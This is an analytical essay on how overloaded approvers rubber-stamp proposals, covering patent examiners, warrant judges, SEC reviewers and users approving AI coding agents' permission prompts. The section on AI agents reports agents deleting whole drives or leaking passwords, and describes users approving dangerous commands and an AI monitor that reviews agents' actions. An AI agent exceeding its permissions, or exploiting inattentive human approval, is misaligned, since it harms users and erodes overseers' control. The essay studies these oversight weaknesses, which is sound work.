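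The rejections also changed as one would expect if examiners were short of time. Obviousness made up 45% of rejections on average, and this share fell by 4.4 points between grade 7 and grade 14. Objections that an invention was useless or of a kind that can't be patented, which need no search, did not become rarer. Examiners also seem to have searched less. On average they supplied about 55% of the prior art listed in a patent, with the applicant supplying the rest, and their share fell by 4 points. This is a crude measure of effort, and it covers only successful applications.

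### Experience and supervision

Promoted examiners have also been in the job longer, and experience might have made them better at recognising good inventions, or lazier. Earlier researchers compared different examiners and found that those with more experience granted more. Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners over time and found that their grant rates rose by about 8 percentage points in the first few years, stayed level until the fifth and then fell, returning to their starting level after 14 years.

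Examiners granted more as soon as they reached grade 14, but by their ninth year in that grade their grant rate had fallen by about 7 percentage points. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to write better rejections, until the next promotion takes away some of the time they need to write them. Higher pay does not seem to explain the increase at promotion, because examiners also got pay rises within a grade while their grant rates fell.

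The effect of supervision is harder to rule out. Up to the ordinary grade 13, a senior colleague has to review an examiner's decisions. The next promotion lets the examiner sign first decisions alone, and grade 14 examiners can sign everything. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates had already risen at the earlier promotions, when signing authority did not change. In the simplest comparison, 13.5 points of the 19-point rise came before any change in authority.

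However, this reply is weaker once years of service are accounted for. More than half of the increase then comes with the last two promotions, when it grows from 5.0 points to 10.8. These promotions cut an examiner's hours by only about 15%, compared with nearly 40% for all earlier promotions combined. Losing an hour may matter more to an examiner who has fewer of them, but lighter supervision probably explains part of this late increase.

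Supervisors may also informally relax their review as an examiner rises through the lower grades, which Frakes and Wasserman concede would change what their results mean. Frakes and Wasserman think this is less likely because examiners who had become careless should have cut back on every kind of rejection, but obviousness rejections fell the most. To produce these results, supervisors would also have had to relax at each promotion and then gradually become strict again.

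### Were the extra patents bad ones?

More grants do not necessarily mean more mistakes, because an experienced examiner may need only half the time. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually get the answer right, so they looked for signs that the extra patents were worth less.

Patent owners have to pay to keep a patent in force, and they tend to let worthless ones lapse. Owners were 22 percentage points less likely to renew a patent after four years if the examiner had granted it at grade 14 instead of grade 7. After eight years the difference was 42 points. Later patents also cited those granted at grade 11 or above less often.

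The fall in renewals looks too large for the additional patents alone to explain. On the highest estimate, a grade 14 examiner grants about 73 of every 100 applications, including 19 that the same examiner would have refused at grade 7. Even if owners had renewed none of these 19, the renewal rate would have fallen by only about a quarter, but after eight years it was down by nearly half. Either hurried examination also lowers the value of patents that examiners would have granted anyway, or something besides time affected renewals. An owner may also drop a valid patent because the product failed.

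In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) used European Patent Office decisions as a better measure of whether US drug patents were granted by mistake. Drug companies that apply for a US patent almost always apply to the European office too, and the legal standards are similar. Many scholars think the European office examines applications more carefully. If it refuses an application that a US examiner granted, the US patent is more likely to be a mistake, though the European office can also be wrong.

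They were mainly interested in secondary patents. A company usually patents a drug's active ingredient first and later applies for patents on features such as the dose or the way patients take it. These expire after the first patent, so they can keep cheaper generic versions off the market. A generic manufacturer can challenge them, but the drug regulator may then have to wait 30 months before approving its product.

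Soon after a promotion, an examiner's grant rate rose, and the share of the examiner's secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points. There was no such effect for active ingredients, whose chemical structures make earlier versions easier to search for. The effect on secondary patents was larger when the US examiner could not have seen the European office's search report. Both results fit a shortage of search time better than a general loss of diligence.

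In 2010, every examiner gained two hours without needing a promotion, which makes this change even more useful as evidence. Measures of validity for secondary drug patents then improved. Experience and signing authority don't readily explain the improvement, although other things may have changed in 2010 too.

The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that giving patent examiners more time might cost more than it saves, because so few patents ever reach a court. On this view, the patent office is rationally inattentive, and judges can closely examine the few patents that turn out to matter. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if examiners had 50% more time for one year's applications for secondary drug patents, the savings on lawsuits alone would exceed the cost of the additional hours.

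Generic drugs would also arrive earlier, by a combined 16.9 years across all the approved drugs affected. Patients would gain far more from this than the examiners' time would cost. But drug companies would expect to earn less and might develop fewer new drugs, so the researchers do not conclude that the change would be worthwhile overall. Their calculation still shows that the office's own budget is a poor guide to how much examiners should read, because most of the harm from a bad drug patent falls on people outside the office.

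### What explains three-minute warrants?

The Utah judges typically spent about three minutes on a warrant application and approved nearly every one. No rule had cut their time, so the warrant study has no equivalent of a promotion. To check whether this speed had a harmless explanation, de Figueiredo and colleagues repeated the analysis without the kinds of warrant that judges said they could read quickly.

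Drink-driving warrants explain only a small part of the short approval times. They were likely to be approved quickly, because officers fill in nearly identical forms and the evidence disappears as the driver's body breaks down the alcohol. They made up about a fifth of approvals and took a median of just under two minutes. Excluding them raised the overall median only from 2 minutes 50 seconds to 3 minutes 11 seconds. Excluding affidavits that closely resembled others did not raise the median at all.

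Some judges suspected that the recorded review times were wrong, because the system had occasionally logged them out in the middle of a review and might have restarted the timer from zero. The researchers found no sign of this, but admit that their copy of the data would probably not show it.

Where the researchers did find a link between length and review time, every ten additional words added about one second. That is 600 words a minute, two and a half times ordinary reading speed, so judges may have skimmed much of the extra text.

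Judges approved 1,863 warrants within a minute, not counting drink-driving warrants and resubmissions. The median affidavit among them had 1,008 words, slightly more than the median for all approvals. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a warrant in which an officer used nearly 2,700 words to justify entering at night without knocking. Another took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The warrant did not name the owner, so on paper the police could have taken any phone that fitted the description.

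To see how common such faults were, the researchers read 231 approved warrants chosen at random. They judged most to be justified, but a few had very thin grounds. In one case, officers found a stolen gun under a car seat and got permission to take DNA from two people without explaining what the DNA would help prove. The researchers could not do the same for refused applications because the state had deleted the text. So nobody knows how many of the 33,500 applications the judges should have refused, and the study contains no detection rate.

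Judges refused about 6% of first submissions, and officers withdrew another 4% before a decision. But some judges approved nearly everything, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. Several officers said they often held an application back until a judge they preferred came on duty. Strict judges may therefore see fewer weak applications, while the most lenient judge sees more.

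### Were the judges too busy?

De Figueiredo and colleagues did not test whether judges approved more applications on busy days, but their figures for Utah's eight judicial districts allow a rough comparison. A district usually has one judge on call at a time. About 15 applications arrived on an average day in the Third District, which covers Salt Lake County, compared with about two every three days in the Seventh. The median approval took around 2 minutes 50 seconds in both districts.

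At three minutes each, 15 applications take 45 minutes. The judge on call has plenty of other work, and some applications arrive at night. The districts may also receive different kinds of warrants, and some use backup judges regularly. Still, if the number of warrants were the main reason for quick approvals, judges in the Seventh District should have taken noticeably longer.

Warrant review was also fast before electronic systems. In a study published in 1985, Richard Van Duizend and colleagues watched 84 warrant proceedings in which officers appeared in person. The median proceeding lasted 2 minutes 12 seconds. Electronic applications have probably increased the number of warrants, but they can't be the whole reason judges decide so quickly.

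Judges have other reasons to assume an application is good without checking further. Nobody argues against the officer, since the person whose home the police want to search doesn't know about the request. A judge who approves too readily could also go years without finding out, because judges seldom learn whether a search found anything. A defendant can later ask a court to exclude the evidence, but in an older study of 7,500 criminal cases, such requests succeeded in only 0.69% of the cases.

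More time would not have caught every bad application. In 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, killed Breonna Taylor in a raid on her home. A judge had reportedly signed five no-knock warrants in 12 minutes, including the one for her home. Investigators later found that officers had lied to obtain that warrant. A slower reading might have raised doubts about the need to enter without knocking, but it would not necessarily have exposed the lie.

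De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest hiring more judges or specialised magistrates, having judges audit random samples of one another's decisions, and telling judges what their warrants led to. They are sceptical of a minimum review time, because a judge could wait for the timer to run out. Hiring more judges may not make reviews any slower if judges in quiet districts are as quick as those in busy ones. Audits and feedback look more promising, because they would give judges a reason to read and a way to discover mistakes.

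De Figueiredo and colleagues cite better evidence on workload, from American appeal courts. After the attacks of September 2001, changes in deportation policy sent a wave of immigration cases to some of these courts. Bert Huang reported in 2011 that the overloaded courts then seemed to find fewer errors in lower-court rulings on civil cases. The judges probably had less time and let more rulings stand. A sudden improvement in the lower courts' work is an unlikely explanation, because the civil cases had nothing to do with immigration.

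### Company reports in the busy season

An official who can choose which files to pursue may deal with overload differently from one who must decide every case. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, does not approve companies' annual reports in advance. A report stands unless the SEC's staff object by sending the company a comment letter with questions or requests for changes. The staff must review each company to some degree at least once every three years, according to Deloitte's *A Roadmap to SEC Comment Letter Considerations Including Industry Insights*.

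An SEC comment letter can contain a single comment or more than 20. If SEC staff have no comments, the company may never learn that they reviewed its report, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Understanding the SEC Comment Letter Process* (2023). Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a careful review that found nothing from no review.

More than 70% of the companies end their financial year in December, so their reports arrive at about the same time. Gunny and Hermis (2019), in *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities*, used this to study how SEC staff behave when they are busy. Busy staff sent fewer comment letters and took longer to send them. They concentrated on the most severe failures to disclose information, and Gunny and Hermis found no evidence that the staff missed more of the serious problems.

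This resembles the model of unequal stakes, in which an overloaded approver stops reading the least important proposals first. Companies with minor faults in their reports seem to benefit from the rush. The result on serious problems is encouraging, but researchers can count only the problems that somebody eventually noticed. Companies also choose when their financial year ends, so those that report in the busy season may differ from others in ways that affect how many letters they receive.

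The SEC's staff can also take longer over a review. The average review took about 48 days from 2019 to 2023, and 54 days in 2023 alone, according to Deloitte's *Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review*. Delay matters more when a company wants to sell new securities, because it normally waits for the staff to finish before going ahead. When the US government reopened in November 2025 after a long shutdown, more than 1,000 registration statements for such sales had piled up, and companies were waiting about 70 days for the first comments. By March 2026 the wait had fallen to about 30 days. An overloaded SEC therefore lets a company's report stand by not commenting on it, but delays sales of new securities.

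### Where time is the cause

The patent studies are the strongest evidence that scarce time causes approval. Examiners granted more patents when they lost hours, and their drug patents held up better when they gained some. Supervision may explain part of the first result but hardly explains the second. Huang's study of appeal courts also supports this conclusion. Gunny and Hermis link a busy season to fewer objections, but their evidence is weaker because companies were not randomly assigned to that season.

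The Utah study shows that judges approve nearly all warrants, and do so quickly, but it doesn't show that lack of time is the reason. To test that, researchers could compare the same judge's decisions on quiet and busy nights. Drink-driving warrants would suit this comparison best, because officers can't wait for a friendlier judge while the driver's blood alcohol is falling.

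## How carefully do people check what AI agents ask to do?

A judge on call in Salt Lake County might see 15 warrant applications in a day. A user of an AI coding agent can see dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day, many of them a single line long. These agents write and test software on the user's own computer, where they can also delete files or leak passwords. To prevent such damage, each prompt asks the user to allow or refuse one action.

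### When a coding agent asks

A coding agent combines a language model with a program that carries out the model's instructions. The user describes a task, such as fixing a fault in a website. The model chooses an action, such as reading a file or running a command, and the program performs it and returns the result. The model then chooses the next action. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that this loop can repeat hundreds of times in one session.

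Agents pause before some actions to show a permission prompt, but products differ in which actions require one. Of the six agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, Anthropic's Claude Code asked before changing a file in the user's project, while Cursor and OpenAI's Codex did not. Five of the six came with lists of patterns for which operating system commands to allow, block or ask about. The user can usually allow the action once, allow similar actions from then on, or refuse. The agent waits for an answer, so someone who wants the task finished has to keep approving its requests.

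### What users approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. But when the agent presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts, so the 97% covers only the requests they still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow anything written in Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

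As with search warrants, the high approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully people check, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users may also refuse many harmless commands, for example because the agent has misunderstood the task.

That would also help explain why they reject so many plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or was changing more than the developer had requested (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because of a risky command. Users can see from a plan whether the agent has understood the task, which they usually can't tell from a single command.

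Plans are also fewer, and easier to judge because they describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the ways agents ask for approval and finds that the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the user the least information. In the earlier formulas, this means that the user is less sure of the right answer to a plan, and that each nat of information about it takes less effort.

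The 39% is not a detection rate, though, because people often reject a plan just to get a better one before the agent has done any work. Approving a plan also doesn't check the commands that follow. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A sensible plan to remove old files can still lead to a command that deletes the wrong folder.

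### One dangerous command

To measure the detection rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a test environment. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour mattered.

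Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89%) and did equally well in long and short sessions. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only six that testers refused.

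| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If both the tester and the check had to approve each command, the detection rate would be 89.6%, barely higher than the 89.0% for the check alone.

A high detection rate means little without knowing what share of harmless commands was refused. Anthropic's article does not give that share for either the testers or the check in this study. The check probably did not succeed just by refusing many commands, since it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in an earlier internal test.

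Real users might do better than the testers, who had no files of their own to lose and could assume that a paid study wouldn't let them wreck anything, much like the students who signed away their first-born child. Real users might also do worse, because people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated. Some testers may have read the command without recognising the danger, so the 13.6% may reflect misunderstanding as well as failure to read.

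The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. People who quickly click through prompts reach the fiftieth sooner than people who read them. Unless the dangerous command appeared at a random point, some of the fall may have occurred because the testers who had seen that many prompts were more likely to be people who click through quickly.

Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default for new sessions, so it had an interest in manual review looking bad. It also chose what to compare and publish. A different set of commands could have given a smaller gap, but a modest bias can't explain a difference as large as 800 against 6. Even if real users were four times as likely as the testers to refuse a dangerous command, they would still approve nearly half of such commands.

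### A test with plain language

An independent experiment found much better detection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and other errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages.

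The 34 participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. They took about eight seconds per action. Only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, but 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have thought helpful. Excluding the phone call, participants stopped about 68% of the excessive actions.

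Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They read descriptions in plain language, saw only 18 requests, and had a much higher chance of meeting a bad one. Rational inattention predicts closer reading under each of these conditions. Like the testers, Yan's participants had nothing of their own at stake, so a lack of stakes probably doesn't fully explain why the testers did so badly. But noticing that nobody asked for a lounge pass takes a different skill from working out what a line of code will do, which limits the comparison.

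### What happens outside experiments

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Some describe security flaws that had not yet caused harm, and others describe agents that deleted whole drives or leaked passwords. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision, with a few reports falling into both groups.

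In one prompt in the collection, an agent asked to run "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command that runs whatever the file setup.py contains. A user could read the whole prompt and still not know what they were approving. Zhong and colleagues conclude that prompts that are too frequent and too uninformative drive people to allow everything. The reports can't show how often this happens, because nobody posts a complaint when an agent behaves well, but they show that some of the failures would have occurred even if the user had read the prompt carefully.

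For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

These answers probably overstate how carefully people check. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

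People who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check the actions it asks to take. Of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This matters because reviewing the code afterwards won't reveal a leaked password or restore a deleted file.

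### Reviewing code written by AI

Developers usually propose changes to a shared project through a pull request, which shows the new code and lets others comment before someone merges it. Agents now write many pull requests. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. Mitchell and colleagues argue more generally that agents produce intermediate steps and output faster than people can meaningfully review them.

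Public records suggest that many changes by coding agents get little attention. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of the merged pull requests from agents in its sample were merged within six minutes of being opened. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. Six minutes isn't long to check a large change, although the developer who gave the agent the task may have read the code before opening the request.

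AI systems also do much of the reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found review activity on 71% of pull requests from agents. On 58% of the reviewed pull requests, all the activity came from other agents. People visibly took part in reviewing about 30% of all the agents' pull requests, though they may have read more of them without commenting.

Whether people are becoming more or less careful is disputed. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents over seven months. They approved 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Most of the remaining reviews contained only comments. The rise was smaller between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth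 to the last. Meanwhile, the pull requests did not get smaller, and approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust. They argue that reviewers who had learned to trust agents would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. Under rational inattention, however, those reviewers would inspect the code less closely, because they would expect fewer bad proposals and so have less reason to read them. Better code would also leave less to comment on, and the researchers had no measure of whether the code had improved.

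Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that human review of agents' code had become more common. In mid-2025, over half of the merged pull requests from agents had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for code written by people. However, for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person to examine the code was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

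Other comparisons also disagree. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' pull requests than of human ones, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found slightly more, though the difference was negligible. There is good evidence of quick merging, but not of a general decline in care. None of these studies planted faults in the code, so they can't show what share of faults reviewers catch.

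### Fatigue, trust or sensible neglect?

Someone might stop reading prompts for at least three reasons. With fatigue, each decision leaves less attention for the next. With learned trust, the user sees a run of harmless requests and becomes convinced that the next will be harmless too. With rational neglect, the user knows roughly how rare dangerous requests are and decides that looking for them isn't worth the time.

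Approving prompts without reading them is easy to justify as rational on small projects. Suppose a developer's time is worth $60 an hour and reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds, or 33 cents of that time. If one prompt in 10,000 would cause $1,000 of damage, reading saves at most 10 cents per prompt on average. If the damage would be $10,000, reading saves up to a dollar, so the developer should read. But a developer who works on a company's database may not bear the full loss, and so may stop reading prompts when it is still worthwhile.

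Learned trust is harder to justify, because a good record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A user who has approved 500 commands without harm can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6 in 1,000 are dangerous. That limit is 60 times the risk in the example. Some harm may also have gone unnoticed, as a leaked password often does.

The three explanations make different predictions, at least in their simplest forms.

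| What changes | Fatigue | Learned trust | Rational neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user takes a long break | More dangerous commands stopped | No change | No change |
| The user discovers a dangerous command they approved | Little change | Many more stopped | Little change if they already knew the risk |
| A missed command would harm the user more | Little change late in a session | Some more stopped | Many more stopped |

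Anthropic's testers stopped fewer commands late in a session. Fatigue could explain this, but so could learned trust, since 50 harmless prompts give people a reason to trust the agent. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving half of the testers a break before the dangerous command.

Yan's study offers some evidence against fatigue as an explanation. A second group of participants saw only 10 of the 18 requests because an automated filter had allowed the rest. They approved 46% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. Seeing fewer requests did not lead to closer scrutiny, perhaps because people assumed the filter had already removed the bad ones. However, 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

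Changes over months look more like learned trust. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* summarises Anthropic data in which people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Tiredness within one session can't explain that rise, but part of it may have come from people who dislike giving up control no longer using the agent. A copy of Anthropic's findings in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have shifted some of their attention from approving each step to watching the overall work.

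Developers also save some of their attention for riskier requests, as rational neglect predicts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Most were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment, where it could do less damage.

But Wu and colleagues found that, for most types of action, developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. So did developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents. Of these, 70% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. If these developers were weighing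 the stakes correctly, they should have been reading more closely. But the answers are self-reported, so people who know the risks may just be more honest about their habits.

All three explanations probably apply to some users. Shorter sessions should help if fatigue is the main cause, but users who have learned to trust the agent need occasional reminders that it can fail. Neither would help with a prompt like "python3 setup.py", because the user needs to know what the command will do.

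### From commands to boards and ministries

None of these studies tested a board or a ministry, and the 13.6% shouldn't be applied to either. A minister who approves a decision drafted by an AI system usually has advisers, a document that gives reasons, and more than a few seconds to decide. In these respects the draft is more like a plan than a single command, and Claude Code users often reject plans. Officials can also correct many decisions before they take effect, while a deleted file may be lost immediately.

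Some of these advantages could be smaller than they look. Users often reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted, which a minister could also notice. It is harder to notice that a well-written draft relies on an invented figure or leaves out an important objection. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said it was difficult to spot problems in agent-written code that looked plausible. Advisers help only if they check the draft themselves, and people often assume somebody else has done so, as the consent agendas showed.

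Pull requests are probably a better comparison than commands for the drafts officials review, because reviewers receive finished work and can discuss it with others. The evidence on pull requests is mixed, which is a reason not to assume that officials will become careless as soon as AI systems write their drafts. The patent examiners are a better guide to what happens if officials must review more drafts in the same number of hours.

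Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn of "oversight saturation" in organisations, in which agents produce more work than people can check and approval becomes a reflex. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, produced their report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, for the Australian government. They base the warning on general research into automation and decision fatigue, not on measurements from government offices.

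To get such measurements, they suggest planting drafts with known errors, much as GAO planted fictitious applicants. An organisation can also use old cases where nobody knows the right answer, by first having people examine them with plenty of time and then comparing the results with what reviewers catch under their usual workload. A ministry could run such tests before letting AI systems draft more of its decisions, and could repeat the tests as the number of drafts grows.

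## What changes when proposals cost almost nothing to make?

The worked examples so far took the number of proposals as given. In practice, a proposer decides whether to make a proposal based on how much work it takes and how likely the approver is to say yes. The work used to deter many weak proposals. Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, calls the effort of contributing to a shared software project "a natural gating mechanism". AI systems can now do much of that work in minutes, while the approver still has a 40-hour week.

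### Attention as a common resource

Economists first studied this problem in junk mail and spam. Senders pay for postage or a phone call, but not for the attention their message takes away from other people's messages. Anderson and de Palma (2008), in *Information Congestion*, therefore treat a recipient's attention as a common resource, like a fishing ground that anyone can use. In their model the recipient can't tell the messages apart from outside and picks some at random. If n messages arrive and the recipient examines φ of them, each has a φ/n chance of being examined. More senders join in until the last one just breaks even:

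(φ/n) × last sender's profit if examined = cost of sending.

Suppose a recipient can examine 200 messages, chosen at random if more arrive. Each of 200 serious senders would earn $100 if their message were examined, and each of an unlimited number of casual senders would earn $10. If a message costs $12 to send, only the serious senders write, and each keeps $88. If the cost falls to $1, casual senders join in until there are 2,000 messages, at which point a one-in-ten chance of earning $10 just covers the cost. Serious senders then keep an average of only $9 each, casual senders gain nothing on average, and the recipient examines about 20 serious messages instead of 200. A charge of $11 per message would restore the earlier result and raise $2,200, which could go back to the senders.

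The recipient's effort is fixed in this example. In Anderson and de Palma's model, recipients also examine fewer messages when the average message is worth less to them, which adds to the damage. They show that when some messages go unread, a small charge on sending makes senders and recipients better off in total, provided the messages worth least to their senders are not the ones worth most to recipients. If recipients already read everything, a charge does harm because it stops messages they would have liked to get.

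Van Zandt (2004) studies senders who choose among many recipients in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*. A charge for sending messages shifts screening from the recipients to the senders, who know what the messages contain. If sending is cheap and senders know well enough who is likely to be interested, the charge can benefit all the senders even if they never get the money back. Each sender stops messaging its least promising recipients and gets more attention from the others.

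AI weakens one part of this argument, because senders may no longer know what they are sending. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, describes contributors who submit code they may not have reviewed and answer questions within minutes with what look like unedited AI replies. A charge would at least give senders a reason to read their own proposals first.

### When proposals pass unread

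A sender gains nothing from a letter that nobody opens, so the number of messages in the example stops growing at 2,000. But where approval is the default, a bad proposal that nobody reads is approved, so a longer queue makes adding another more attractive. Suppose a bad proposal costs $20 to make and brings its proposer $100 if it is approved. In the earlier example with a fixed attention budget, the approver stopped 95% of the bad proposals in a pile of about 100, but only 52% in a pile of about 420. The proposer could expect $5 from the smaller pile and $48 from the larger one, so the bad proposal is worth making only when the pile is large.

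If quality keeps falling and the approver notices, they eventually start reading again. With good proposals still worth +1 and bad ones −10, an approver with an attention cost of λ = 12 approves everything unread as long as at least 94.2% of proposals are good. At λ = 50, that threshold drops to about 91.8%. An approver who reads nothing can therefore let through up to 58 bad proposals per 1,000 at λ = 12 and 82 at λ = 50. The table shows the effect of falling quality for λ = 12.

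| Share of bad proposals | Detection rate | Bad proposals approved per 1,000 | Good proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 50 | 0% |
| 6% | 6% | 56 | 3% |
| 7% | 31% | 49 | 15% |
| 8% | 49% | 41 | 28% |
| 10% | 74% | 26 | 54% |

This recovery harms careful proposers. When 10% of proposals are bad, the approver refuses more than half of the good ones, because closer reading would take too much attention. Proposers also share the approver's trust, so careless ones reduce it for everyone.

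How far quality falls depends on what a bad proposal costs to make. If it costs $20 and earns $100 when approved, making bad proposals is profitable until the approver stops 80% of them. At λ = 12 this happens when about 10.6% of proposals are bad, and the approver then also refuses 62% of the good ones. If AI reduces the cost to $1, bad proposals are profitable until the approver stops 99% of them, which at λ = 12 means refusing more than 97% of the good ones. This assumes that people with good proposals keep submitting them despite the refusals, which many wouldn't. An approver with λ = 2 could stop the same 99% and refuse only 29% of the good proposals. When proposals cost very little to make and λ is high, an approver who knows what share of them are bad does best by refusing almost every proposal.

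An approver who can't see this may keep approving. Suppose the share of good proposals falls to 80%, but an approver at λ = 12 still believes it is 95%. Approving everything now loses 1.2 per proposal on average, and the approver's files look the same as before. News of the losses has to come from outside those files, and it may come late or, as with many of Utah's warrants, never. Even when harm is discovered, a proposer who makes one proposal in 1,000 hardly affects the approver's opinion of proposals as a whole, and so has little reason to be careful unless the approver keeps track of who proposed what.

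### Grants and code

A reviewer has to approve a grant or a change to a project's code, so a bad proposal doesn't get through if reviewers do nothing. When reviewers are overloaded, they fall behind or stop taking new proposals.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) now accepts at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher, not counting those for training or conferences. The limit began with applications due on 25 September 2025. NIH (2025) explained that large numbers of applications from one person "may unfairly strain" its review process, and reported that AI tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 in a single round. It also stopped considering applications substantially developed by AI. To comply, the University of California, San Francisco requires its researchers to certify that the ideas are their own, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission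 Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*.

NIH expected the limit to affect relatively few people. The limit stops a researcher from sending 40 applications, but it would not prevent a general increase. If 10,000 researchers who used to apply once a year began to apply twice, NIH would have 10,000 more applications to review, and none of those researchers would have reached the limit.

Volunteers and a few paid developers maintain curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations. From 2019 the project paid people who reported security flaws. Over 15% of reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. In *The pressure* and other posts, Stenberg (2026), who founded the project, blames much of the decline on AI-generated reports. He first asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but according to the news site LWN, they stopped admitting it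 after three or four reports. Bans failed because people could open a new account the next day.

At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports to remove the incentive to invent them. The number of reports soon fell, but curl had also moved its reporting system, which may have deterred some people. Money probably only partly explains the original surge, since other open-source projects that paid for reports had no similar rise.

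By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and this time the quality was higher than ever. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) describes the new reports as usually accurate but too wordy, and argues that ignoring them would leave users exposed. The maintainers accepted no new reports throughout July, except from customers with support contracts, and postponed a release by two weeks to deal with the backlog (*curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg, 2026). In October about ten reports a day arrived for a time. Deterring bad proposals would not have solved this, because the maintainers lacked time to handle the good ones.

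Curl's maintainers investigate reports before acting on them, so they could see the decline in 2025 and the recovery in 2026. A judge who approves warrants in under a minute has no record of investigations that would show a similar change.

Other projects have trouble with pull requests, partly because contributors benefit even if the project doesn't. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that many contributors want a record of accepted changes to impress recruiters. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, studied requests that maintainers had labelled as low-quality AI output. These increased from mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely accepted them, usually closed them within three days and mostly gave no reason. The low acceptance rate is unsurprising, since maintainers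 had already judged these requests to be bad. Some of the reasons they gave amounted to "looks AI to me", so they may have rejected some good work.

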